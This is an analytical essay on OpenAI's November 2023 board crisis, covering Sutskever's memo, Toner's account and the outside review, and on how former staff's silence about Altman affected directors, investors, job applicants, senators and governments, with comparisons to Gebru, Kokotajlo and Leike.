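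The disclosure also shows that Daniela Amodei still had a stake in OpenAI after leaving. Under the company's usual terms, she would have had to sign a general release to keep it. This makes it more likely that she signed some agreement, though the founders could have negotiated different terms.

Karnofsky is not known to have said publicly what his wife or brother-in-law told him about Altman, or whether he passed any of it on. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, which did not announce the hiring but confirmed it to Fortune (2025). At Sutskever's later deposition, one of OpenAI's lawyers used a series of questions to link Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky, and then to the Amodeis and Anthropic. The lawyers could have raised the same connections about anything the leavers told the board through Karnofsky.

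### How Sutskever built his case

Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. He objected to the word "planning" because the idea had not been feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all left the board during 2023 for their own reasons, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. That left three insiders and three non-executive directors.

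In the autumn Sutskever told the non-executive directors what he thought of Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, but not to Altman, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also sent them a shorter history of complaints about Brockman. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

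Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One exchange concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When she checked with Jason Kwon, whom Altman had cited, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative has called the matter "not a big deal".

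Murati and Sutskever had also voiced doubts to others that year. According to Karen Hao's reporting, as summarised by Fortune, Murati told staff she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and Sutskever said Altman should not have "the finger on the button".

The memo was long but relied partly on claims Sutskever had not checked. He wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, and she had heard it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He didn't check the safety-review story with Kwon either, and in 2025 he could not say whether the model had gone through the review. The memo suggested several people for the directors to talk to, but Sutskever knew of no conversation with any of them. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge",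 though he didn't say his conclusion had been wrong. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

The former staff had the first-hand knowledge that the memo lacked. They appeared in its section on Altman pitting people against each other. One example, headed "Daniela versus Mira", came from Murati. Another concerned Dario Amodei wanting to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these demands. He told the lawyers that he thought the demands were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

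So Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley received an account of the 2020 quarrel from someone on the other side of it. In that account, Altman's fault was indecision. The published questioning about this part of the memo did not cover the dispute over the Microsoft contract, which Amodei regarded as a betrayal.

### What the directors had noticed themselves

Toner gave her account in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show, and Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* printed the transcript. She said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied. The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She said he also gave them inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked.

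Toner had checked Altman's claims at least once. According to the New Yorker, Altman assured the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4, the company's next model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. As McCauley left that meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned it during hours of briefing the directors.

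The ChatGPT story is better supported than most of Toner's claims but may matter less. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, quotes Toner as testifying that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things". Zilis, then a director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was hardly a neutral witness in his lawsuit. OpenAI's later directors pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project and the model behind it had been available for more than eight months. Few people inside the company expected it to become important.

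In October 2023 two executives told the directors about their own experiences with Altman, which Toner said they "hadn't felt comfortable sharing before". She didn't name them, but they were probably Murati and Sutskever. They spoke of "psychological abuse", the phrase the Amodeis reportedly used years earlier. Two sets of colleagues may have independently had the same experience, or people who worked together may have picked up each other's words. Toner complained that the executives later played down what they had said. Murati told the New Yorker in 2026 that everything she had shared was accurate.

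### What Toner and McCauley knew about 2020

Toner joined the board nine months after the safety staff left. In the 2024 interview she argued that distrust of Altman was not new, citing his removal from Y Combinator and two attempts by managers at Loopt, his first company, to get its board to dismiss him. She said reporters had uncovered this history since November 2023. She didn't mention the Amodeis, although the Times had reported in November 2023 that they had approached OpenAI's own board, the most relevant precedent she could have given. She may have known little about it. She may also have been keeping board business confidential, or avoiding Anthropic's name because critics already accused her of favouring the company.

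McCauley had been a director since November 2018, so she must have known that a large group of senior people had left. The jury in Musk's lawsuit saw parts of her video deposition in May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and what senior leaders were reporting. She also described "repeated crisis events" arising from his behaviour. Nothing in the site's report indicates that anyone asked her about the Amodeis' complaints.

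The public testimony doesn't establish whether Toner or McCauley knew of the 2020 approach. The New Yorker investigation says only that directors received Sutskever's memos, though Semafor's summary of it can be read as saying that they had also seen Amodei's notes. Amodei had marked the notes "Private: Do Not Share", and although colleagues passed them around Silicon Valley, there is no evidence that they reached the board before it acted.

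### The firing and the call with Anthropic

On 17 November 2023 the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They had told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Their public statement said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft heard moments beforehand. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, who called the affair "amateur city", testified that he could not get a straight answer from the board and suspected "jealousy" or miscommunication, according to California Insider.

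More than 95% of employees asked for Altman's return, and some of the people who had accused him were soon working with him again. Murati texted him during the crisis that things were "very bad" (Fortune, 2026), and she eventually signed the employees' letter. Sutskever, who had expected staff not to feel strongly either way, also signed it. Altman was back in less than five days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

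Toner gave several reasons why staff had supported Altman. Colleagues told them the company would collapse without him. A coming tender offer would make many of them rich, and those with bad experiences feared retaliation if he returned. Fear may explain why some critics kept quiet or signed the letter calling for his return, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason such a large majority signed. Many employees liked working for Altman, and the board had given them no reason to change their minds.

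One or two days after the firing, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. This account relies on Sutskever, who testified from memory two years after that chaotic weekend. He said Toner told the board about the proposal, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but he didn't know which side had made the first approach. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the directors, and Sutskever recalled them expressing "excitement" about the idea, as The Information reported when the deposition became public. They also raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever said he had been very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive, and Toner seemed the most supportive of all.

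The call hurt the leavers' credibility as witnesses against Altman. Whatever they knew, they had now considered taking his job.

### The outside review

The departing directors made an independent inquiry a condition of giving up their seats. Bret Taylor, a former technology chief of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board and commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. They have stressed that the old board asked them to serve. Altman had also texted Nadella about both men in advance, proposing that "bret handles the investigation".

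WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the outcome in about 800 words. The firm found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors.

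Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not released the report to employees, the press or the public. The New Yorker later reported that there was no written report, only oral briefings. One employee told the magazine that the investigators had wanted to hear about the boardroom drama "and not the history of his integrity". Lawyers involved in the review defended it as independent and comprehensive, and Taylor called it thorough.

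Taylor answered Toner's podcast interview with a statement that OpenAI was disappointed she "continues to revisit these issues". He cited the review and the number of employees who had asked for Altman's return, but did not respond to her specific examples. In The Economist, he and Summers rejected her and McCauley's claims and wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". This is evidence of how Altman treated them, but he had helped choose them as directors and they had just kept him in his job, so he had good reason to be open with them.

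The review and Toner's account conflict less than either side suggests. Toner said the directors acted because they could not trust Altman, and according to the review, they acted because trust had broken down. Neither blames an unsafe product. The accounts differ on whether losing trust in him was a safety matter, and Toner has the better argument, because the directors depended on his word to know whether the company was following its own safety procedures. It is less clear that they had enough evidence to stop trusting him. The review's published summary doesn't settle this, and nothing in it indicates that the investigators questioned the people who had left in 2020–2021.

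### What an account from 2020 could have changed

If the Amodeis had given the directors a written account in December 2020, Altman and Brockman would have read it too, unless it went only to the non-executives. It might have turned a rumour into something McCauley and D'Angelo had to answer. It would have mattered more to Toner, provided that somebody kept it where a new director would find it, and the disputed record of Karnofsky's vote gives some reason to doubt that. A public account would have reached Toner before she joined the board, and would also have reached everyone else who was thinking of joining.

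More evidence would probably not have led to Altman's removal in 2020 or 2021. The directors had reportedly heard complaints and kept him. Altman and Brockman had votes on the board, Sutskever thought Amodei's demands were unfair, and Hoffman was on good terms with Altman. When Sutskever later changed his mind, he still waited at least a year for the board to shrink. The 2020 complaint was also easy to dismiss because it came with demands that would have given more power to the people who made it.

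An early account would most likely have helped by improving what the directors asked for. A director who heard Amodei's allegation that Altman had misled him about the Microsoft veto could have asked to see the contract. Finding the veto there would have given that director a strong reason to request documents routinely instead of relying on Altman's assurances. Toner's request in December 2022 shows how much a single check could turn up. If the safety panel had been sending its decisions straight to the directors since 2021, they would not have had to learn about India from an employee on the way out of a meeting. They might still have missed ChatGPT, which nobody regarded as a major release.

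It would also have changed how they judged each new incident. Toner said that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case. Such explanations are harder to accept from someone with a documented history of them, and a record that began in 2019 would have been three years longer than what she had seen herself. But directors who had read Amodei's notes first might have mistaken ordinary confusion for deceit.

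It is hardest to argue that a public accusation would have swayed staff and investors. By November 2023 it would have been three years old and would have come from the head of a competitor. Researchers who believed it might never have joined OpenAI, which would have left Altman with an even more loyal workforce. The employees who wanted him back had a share sale at stake that valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft had obtained the veto that Amodei complained about, so Nadella was unlikely to hold it against Altman.

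A public record might still have helped the directors explain themselves. They could not describe the incidents in Sutskever's memo without exposing him and Murati, who both still worked at OpenAI, which may be one reason they said so little. If former executives had already made similar accusations under their own names, the directors could have cited those. Staff would at least have known what "not consistently candid" meant. I doubt this would have won most of them over, but it might have given the board a few days to make its case.

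The directors could also have asked the former staff privately. Sutskever recalled no discussion of speaking to the people named in his memo, and no public testimony describes anyone asking the Amodeis for evidence before the vote. The directors had good reason to be cautious, because a call to Anthropic could have leaked and would have looked like a plot with a rival. But within two days of the firing, they were discussing a merger with Anthropic by phone.

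## What funders, investors and governments could not learn

People besides OpenAI's directors were deciding how far to trust Sam Altman. Between 2021 and 2023, Microsoft put another $12 billion into the company, safety researchers chose whether to work there, and the American and British governments accepted its promises. None of them could dismiss Altman, but he needed their money, labour or goodwill.

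A warning from the staff who left in 2020–2021 might have changed a decision, or it might only have prompted a question or left a record for somebody to look up later. People who say the silence did harm usually mean that a warning would have changed a decision, which is the hardest of these effects to show. The last column of the table is a judgement about which effect was most likely.

| Audience | Decisions in 2021–2023 | Private channel to the leavers | Likeliest effect of a public warning |
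|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Whether to fund OpenAI again, what to do about the board seat | Yes, through Holden Karnofsky's family | A record for other donors |
| Anthropic's first backers | Whether to fund a rival to OpenAI | Yes, directly | Little |
| Microsoft | $2 billion in 2021, $10 billion in 2023 | None known | Questions about the board |
| Safety researchers | Whether to join OpenAI | Only for people who knew the leavers | Some different choices (speculative) |
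| US senators | What rules to propose | Possible, undocumented | Questions to Altman under oath (speculative) |
| White House and UK government | Whether to accept voluntary promises | Possible, undocumented | Tighter terms (speculative) |

### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, paid over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. The foundation wanted to encourage alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems, and it thought OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned with us".

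The foundation disclosed its personal connections to OpenAI's researchers on its 2017 grant page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised the foundation on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The foundation also disclosed that OpenAI's staff had reviewed the page before publication. That is a reasonable courtesy to a grantee, but it meant that OpenAI had reviewed the public description of its own leadership.

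Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. In the thorough review, it would ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, and whether the foundation's involvement was helping it become one. The three years ended in 2020, as relations between Altman and the Amodeis were collapsing. The grant page still lists these questions without answers.

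Little has emerged since. In an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, recorded after the split, Karnofsky said the board seat had let the foundation help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time". Responding to the interviewer's criticism, he rejected the claim that OpenAI had been bad for the world, though he agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare. His answer didn't address Altman's honesty.

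In an online discussion of the grant, someone who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky wrote that Karnofsky had pressed the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter was unsure how much more could legally be shared. Another participant remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the board seat had led to positive changes, which she could not describe because of a non-disclosure agreement. Confidentiality thus hid the foundation's successes as well as any warnings, so other donors could not verify either.

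The foundation probably lost nothing from the leavers' public silence, since its executive director was married to one of them, and I doubt a newspaper article could have told him much. Other donors lost more. A smaller funder deciding whether to pay for work with OpenAI, or to copy the foundation's approach of buying a board seat, could see that the best-informed philanthropist in the field had made the grant and defended it, but not what he had heard since.

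Some people in the AI safety community later called the board seat one of their most important assets and were surprised that nobody had fought harder to keep it. Helen Toner probably took over Karnofsky's seat, but one friendly director out of about nine was in a weak position. If donors had known in 2021 how badly things had gone, they might have pressed for a second seat. This is speculation, and OpenAI could have refused, since it no longer needed their money as much.

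### Microsoft and Anthropic's first backers

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It invested more than nine-tenths of that money after those safety staff had left.

Microsoft, though, already knew more than the leavers did about their most serious allegation. Its negotiators knew whether Altman had ever asked Microsoft to give up the veto over an acquisition, while Amodei had only suspicions. A public accusation could only have told Microsoft that OpenAI's vice president of research felt deceived about the veto.

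Microsoft seems to have known much less about how unstable OpenAI's leadership was. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported Satya Nadella's testimony that a director should have called him before the board dismissed Altman, because Microsoft was the "largest investor and strategic partner". After the dismissal, he worried that the staff would leave en masse. If he had known before committing $10 billion that senior researchers had reportedly asked the same board to remove Altman three years before it did so, he would have had good reason to ask how a dismissal would work and who would tell him. He might also have wanted a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which Microsoft obtained after the crisis.

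It is much less likely that Microsoft would have invested less. When the directors did accuse Altman of a lack of candour, Nadella offered to hire him and Brockman, partly to keep them from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. This is an imperfect test because the directors gave him no specifics and he had customers to reassure. But he also told the court that Microsoft would still have had its stake in the technology if OpenAI had imploded, and an investor in that position can tolerate a chief executive whose colleagues distrust him.

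Anthropic's first investors had far better access. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million round of May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, took part. Both had funded work on AI risk for years. Any investor would ask why a dozen people had just left a leading laboratory, and the founders had good reason to answer. Nobody has published what the founders said, so we can only infer that these backers heard a fuller account than the one in the press release.

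If they did, the information went to people who used it to make an investment. It helped create a competitor but did not help anyone oversee OpenAI. Private networks also don't reliably catch dishonesty. Anthropic's founders were the people best placed to warn others about OpenAI's chief executive, but they evidently had no warning about Sam Bankman-Fried, who led their next funding round, of $580 million, in April 2022. His cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in a fraud seven months later.

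### People deciding whether to work at OpenAI

OpenAI needed safety researchers to do the work and to show that it took the work seriously. Applicants could read the company's papers and charter and see who would manage them, but they could not tell whether a safety team had any power over a release. Knowing about OpenAI's reported refusal to give Amodei's side that power would have helped someone comparing job offers more than any opinion about Altman's character.

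The staff who left could also have made a broader argument without accusing anyone of lying. According to the Journal's account in To Vima, Amodei wrote a long memo in his last weeks at OpenAI that distinguished two kinds of AI company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling products. A "public-good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo was internal, but publishing its argument would not have revealed any contract or product plan. If Anthropic's founders had published a version in 2021 and said plainly that they thought OpenAI had the proportions wrong, applicants would have had a specific claim to raise with their interviewers and a standard by which to judge Anthropic.

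Some applicants could ask around, because the two companies' safety staff still moved in the same social circle. A researcher already living in San Francisco might hear a good deal over dinner, while a doctoral student in Warsaw would have had to rely on the companies' websites. People with the fewest contacts, who would often have been younger, most needed a public account.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find jobs it considers socially valuable, has advertised safety posts at OpenAI. A career adviser who had heard complaints about the company in confidence could steer a candidate away without explaining why, or share the vacancy without mentioning the complaints. Either way, the candidate had nothing to check. Advice from one of Anthropic's founders also carried a conflict of interest, because they were hiring for the same kinds of job.

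A warning seems most likely to have changed the decisions of researchers considering jobs at OpenAI. A small concern could sway a researcher with two similar offers, whereas Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and so a strong reason to stay. Even so, this is speculative. Kokotajlo had noticed the departures on the day OpenAI announced them, and he still joined. Some people would have joined because they were worried, reasoning that a company with poor safety habits needs careful staff more than a company with good ones.

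It is also unclear that the public would have gained if applicants had stayed away, since OpenAI would still have released its models, with fewer people inside to object. The information would more certainly have helped applicants bargain. An applicant who knew that a predecessor felt OpenAI had broken its promises to him would have asked for written guarantees of computing power, freedom to publish and a say over releases.

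### The Senate hearings of May and July 2023

Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and well-known critic of the industry (Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*). Neither had worked at OpenAI, so neither could say from experience whether Altman described it accurately.

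Sam Altman began his 2023 Senate testimony by describing OpenAI's corporate structure, products and safety work, and said the company had held back GPT-4 for more than six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023). His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), presented OpenAI as founded on the belief that safe and beneficial AI offers tremendous possibilities. He asked for regulation, which GeekWire (2023) called "a marked contrast from tech leaders of the past", and said it should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI.

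The senators showed some interest in who controlled OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's stake came up. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he had no equity in the company. Toner said a year later that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI has maintained that he had no financial interest in the fund. The safety staff who left in 2020–2021 could not have helped the senators with this, because OpenAI launched the fund after they left.

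Toner was a better witness on the safety of GPT-4 than the staff who had left. She was a serving director and had checked the model's approvals five months before the hearing, so she had recent, documentary evidence about the process Altman was describing to Congress. The leavers' evidence was two and a half years old. It could have prompted a senator to ask for such documents but was no substitute for them.

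Another *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July, alongside the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. This time one witness did know how OpenAI worked. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) introduced Anthropic as a public benefit corporation that "aims to lead by example" in making AI systems safer and more controllable. Anyone who knew the history could see the implied comparison with other companies.

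Senator Richard Blumenthal's office put election security first in its summary of his questions (*Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*). Senator Josh Hawley's office said he asked about supply chains, jobs moving abroad and Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms (*Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

Hawley's question about Big Tech came close to Amodei's complaint about the Microsoft veto. The veto would have been a good example for a senator worried about that kind of influence. But the story concerned a confidential contract, and Amodei could not prove the worst part of it. His own company had also taken money from Google by then, so he was not well placed to criticize big investors.

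The disputed 2017 plan to sell AGI to governments would have drawn more attention. According to the Journal, Amodei thought selling it to Russia or China would amount to treason. Senators anxious about China would very likely have focused on the plan, even though it had been dropped more than five years before the hearings and had little bearing on how the company tested GPT-4.

I doubt that the silence changed any legislation, because Congress passed no general AI law in 2023. But a senator who knew that senior staff had complained to the board about Altman might have asked him whether it was true and what the directors had done about it. Altman was under oath, so even an evasive answer would have been on the record, and the directors who dismissed him that November could have compared it with what they knew.

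### The voluntary commitments and the UK summit

Four days before Amodei's testimony, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test their models inside and outside the company before release, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased models from theft, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. There was no penalty for breaking these commitments. The president announced the agreement alongside Brockman, who represented OpenAI, and Amodei, who represented Anthropic and had refused to go on working with Brockman.

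When there is no penalty for breaking a promise, outsiders have to rely on the honesty of the person who makes it. The leavers' doubts about Altman were more relevant to whether he would keep his promises than to any technical question about the models. But a ceremony where every company signed the same text was a bad place to say that one signature was worthless. Anthropic wanted the commitments to succeed, and its rivals would have treated an attack on OpenAI as an attempt to wreck the commitments.

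The founders did give governments a general version of the warning. Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director, told the UN Security Council that same month that governments could not leave AI development to private companies alone. An official could act on that by building up a public testing body, but the warning gave no reason to watch one company more closely than another.

The British government had reached much the same view by November, when it held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, said that companies should not be left to mark their own homework. Several companies, including OpenAI, agreed to let government institutes test new models before release. Officials who held this view already assumed that a company's account of itself was not enough, so an accusation against Altman would have strengthened the policy without changing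 its direction. It might have led them to ask for more, such as fixed deadlines for access, internal safety documents and interviews with staff, though this is a guess and the companies could have refused.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman 15 days after the summit ended. At the trial in 2026, Toner said the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" that "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than a single cause (Fortune). In November 2023, the governments that had just negotiated with Altman got only the board's short public statement. They had no earlier public complaint to compare it with, so they could not tell whether the problem was longstanding or a sudden quarrel.

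It is unclear what a government could have done with the leavers' account, even if it had believed all of it. No American agency licensed AI models, and most of the alleged conduct probably broke no law. The closest legal basis for action was investor protection. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether OpenAI's investors had been misled, after the board said that Altman had not been candid. A vague statement from a credible source was apparently enough to start an inquiry, which suggests that a detailed complaint in 2021 could have started one too. But because the SEC's job is to protect investors, it would have had little interest in whether a safety team could stop a product, and the laws on reporting AI risks came later.

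### Former OpenAI staff in public posts

Governments also hired people who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano advised the British government's AI taskforce in 2023 and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British institute. In principle, officials could now ask these colleagues what OpenAI was like, but when the exit agreements became public in May 2024, people began to wonder whether they were free to answer.

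The critics accepted that a company may protect its trade secrets, and objected only to a promise never to criticise it. One of them put the chance that Christiano had signed such a promise at about 50%, and thought he should not have accepted the post if he had signed one and could not disclose it. The American institute sets standards and cannot regulate, but the critics thought that people who set standards should also be free of unusual legal obligations.

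Their case rested mainly on secrecy. If an official declares that she owns OpenAI equity, people can take that into account. They can't do the same if she has promised not to disparage the company in order to keep the equity, and isn't allowed to mention the promise. She may truthfully say that it has never affected her work, but outsiders would be unwise to rely on her word. One participant imagined the lead author of an evaluation that made OpenAI look worse than its competitors. She could reasonably fear that the company would call the evaluation disparaging, whether or not a court agreed.

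Neither Christiano nor Leung is known to have said publicly whether they signed, though either may have told their employer privately. Kelsey Piper guessed that OpenAI had released everyone in this group who had been bound. If so, Christiano would have held his American post under the clause for only a few weeks. Geoffrey Irving, who also went to the British institute, was never bound, so not all former OpenAI staff in government had this problem.

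Jacob Hilton thought the critics were exaggerating. He argued that such officials already avoid attacking companies so as not to look partisan, and said he would be surprised if the non-disparagement clause constrained their official duties. He added that several of these jobs require people to give up their equity, which would remove OpenAI's strongest means of pressure. When others pushed back, he conceded that his first comment had been unbalanced. He accepted that the agreements were highly inappropriate and did more damage when the person who signed was more credible, but still denied that disparagement was part of the job.

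Hilton is persuasive about published work, because an evaluator who reports that a model failed a test is not insulting its maker. His argument is weaker for private advice. The most valuable thing a former employee could tell a minister before a summit might be that she would not rely on Altman's assurance without seeing the documents. Under the 2024 wording, that could count as a disparaging remark to a third party. The release made exceptions only for American agencies, so an adviser in London would have had less protection than one in Washington. Nobody has shown that any official held back such a remark.

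The participants also suggested remedies. One said Christiano could announce that his agreement did not cover his government work. This would end the worry if he was right, and if he was wrong, OpenAI would have to take a public official to arbitration to enforce a secret promise, which it would hardly want to do. Another proposed that anyone taking an independent leadership post should declare that they have no conflicts of interest, including legal duties not to criticise a company, and that all such posts should have the same rule on selling equity. Governments could ask about such duties before appointing anyone.

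## What people who resigned in public told overseers

Nobody can know what Anthropic's founders would have achieved by warning the public in 2021. The best guide is how people reacted to others who criticised AI companies under their own names, some of them with complaints similar to the founders'. The earliest useful case began four weeks before OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure.

### Timnit Gebru and Google

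Timnit Gebru co-led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. On 2 December 2020 she announced on Twitter that the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Fortune (2020) reported that both sides traced her departure to a research paper that Google had asked her and her co-authors to withdraw from a conference. The paper dealt with racial bias in large language models, which Google already used in its search engine. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on reducing the problems it described. Gebru called the review opaque and irregular.

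The paper came out in March 2021, so any outside researcher could read its references and judge whether Dean's criticism was fair. But only Google's records could show how managers had reviewed the paper and whether they had treated Gebru differently from other scientists.

On 17 December 2020, nine members of Congress, led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, wrote to Google's chief executive with questions about Gebru's departure. Senators raised her case again the following June in a letter pressing Google for a racial equity audit. They might well have written that letter without her case, since they also complained about Google's search engine, its advertising, YouTube, and an app for identifying skin conditions, which worked poorly on dark skin (KPBS, 2021).

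Google finished an internal inquiry in February 2021 and declined to say what it had found. It promised to simplify the process for publishing research, handle sensitive departures differently and tie senior managers' pay partly to diversity goals, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Dean apologised for a lack of sensitivity. Research executives told staff at a meeting that they would change the review of scientists' work before July, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021), a Reuters report.

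Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reported that Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, on the day it announced the end of the inquiry. A source said she had been searching her work messages for evidence that supported Gebru.

OpenAI announced its departures 12 days after the congressional letter to Google, and no legislator is known to have asked OpenAI about them. But Gebru's openness explains only part of the difference. Google was one of the largest companies in the world, and Congress was already investigating it. Legislators also understand workplace discrimination, and the law covers it. Few of them had heard of OpenAI, which was a small company, and a quarrel about whether Microsoft could veto the sale of a laboratory would have puzzled most of them. Gebru also had a paper that people could read. Still, her case shows that some people in Washington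 were listening to AI researchers before ChatGPT.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal and the test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo had noticed the 2020 departures from outside OpenAI before he joined the company in 2022. He resigned in April 2024 and said he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement so that he would remain free to say so. Refusing put at risk a stake worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

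His best-known charge, quoted in TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble*, was that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first there". An overseer could not do much with that, because it is a judgement about pace and motive. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, which is also a judgement.

His refusal to sign was more useful because it helped expose the exit terms. OpenAI could not dismiss the terms as a difference of opinion, and it dropped its threat to vested equity within a week.

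Kokotajlo also said that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's deployment safety board approved it, Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in June 2024. Some OpenAI staff believed that the test used an unreleased version of GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model, but the company soon acknowledged that it had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

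Kokotajlo had this story second-hand, but he was right on the main point. The director Tasha McCauley had heard privately of the same breach from an employee about 18 months earlier, but it took Kokotajlo's public account to get a large company to withdraw a denial. No regulator or legislator is known to have acted on the correction. No law had required the safety board's approval, and by then the model had been on the market for over a year.

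In 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might escape human control, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. The scenario is a forecast and contains no allegations about OpenAI's internal affairs. Kokotajlo's public resignation probably helped him find readers for it.

### Jan Leike's complaint about computing power

Jan Leike joined OpenAI around the time the Anthropic founders left. By 2024 he and Sutskever led its Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever, and explained why on Twitter two days later. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as TheWrap quoted him.

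Leike's remark about computing power was easier to check than the one about products, which got most of the attention. In July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's problem over the next four years. Within days of Leike's resignation, Fortune reported that several people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received close to that much. Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do, but he did not say how much computing power the team had received.

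In July 2024 five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to OpenAI and asked, among other things, whether it would honour the 20% promise. OpenAI answered that it would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. This differed from the original promise in two ways. The original covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which would be only 2% of the total if the company's computing power grew tenfold, so the later version could be far more generous. But "safety work across the whole company" can include filtering a chatbot's answers, which OpenAI needed to do anyway to sell the product. Leike's team, which OpenAI had dissolved by then, had worked on a problem with no immediate customers.

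The senators got a reply they could not verify without a definition of safety work and regular figures for computing use. Amodei reportedly demanded in 2020 that the safety team be able to stop a release. Compliance with that demand would have been easier to check, because a team either has that power or doesn't.

### Saunders, Krueger and Campbell

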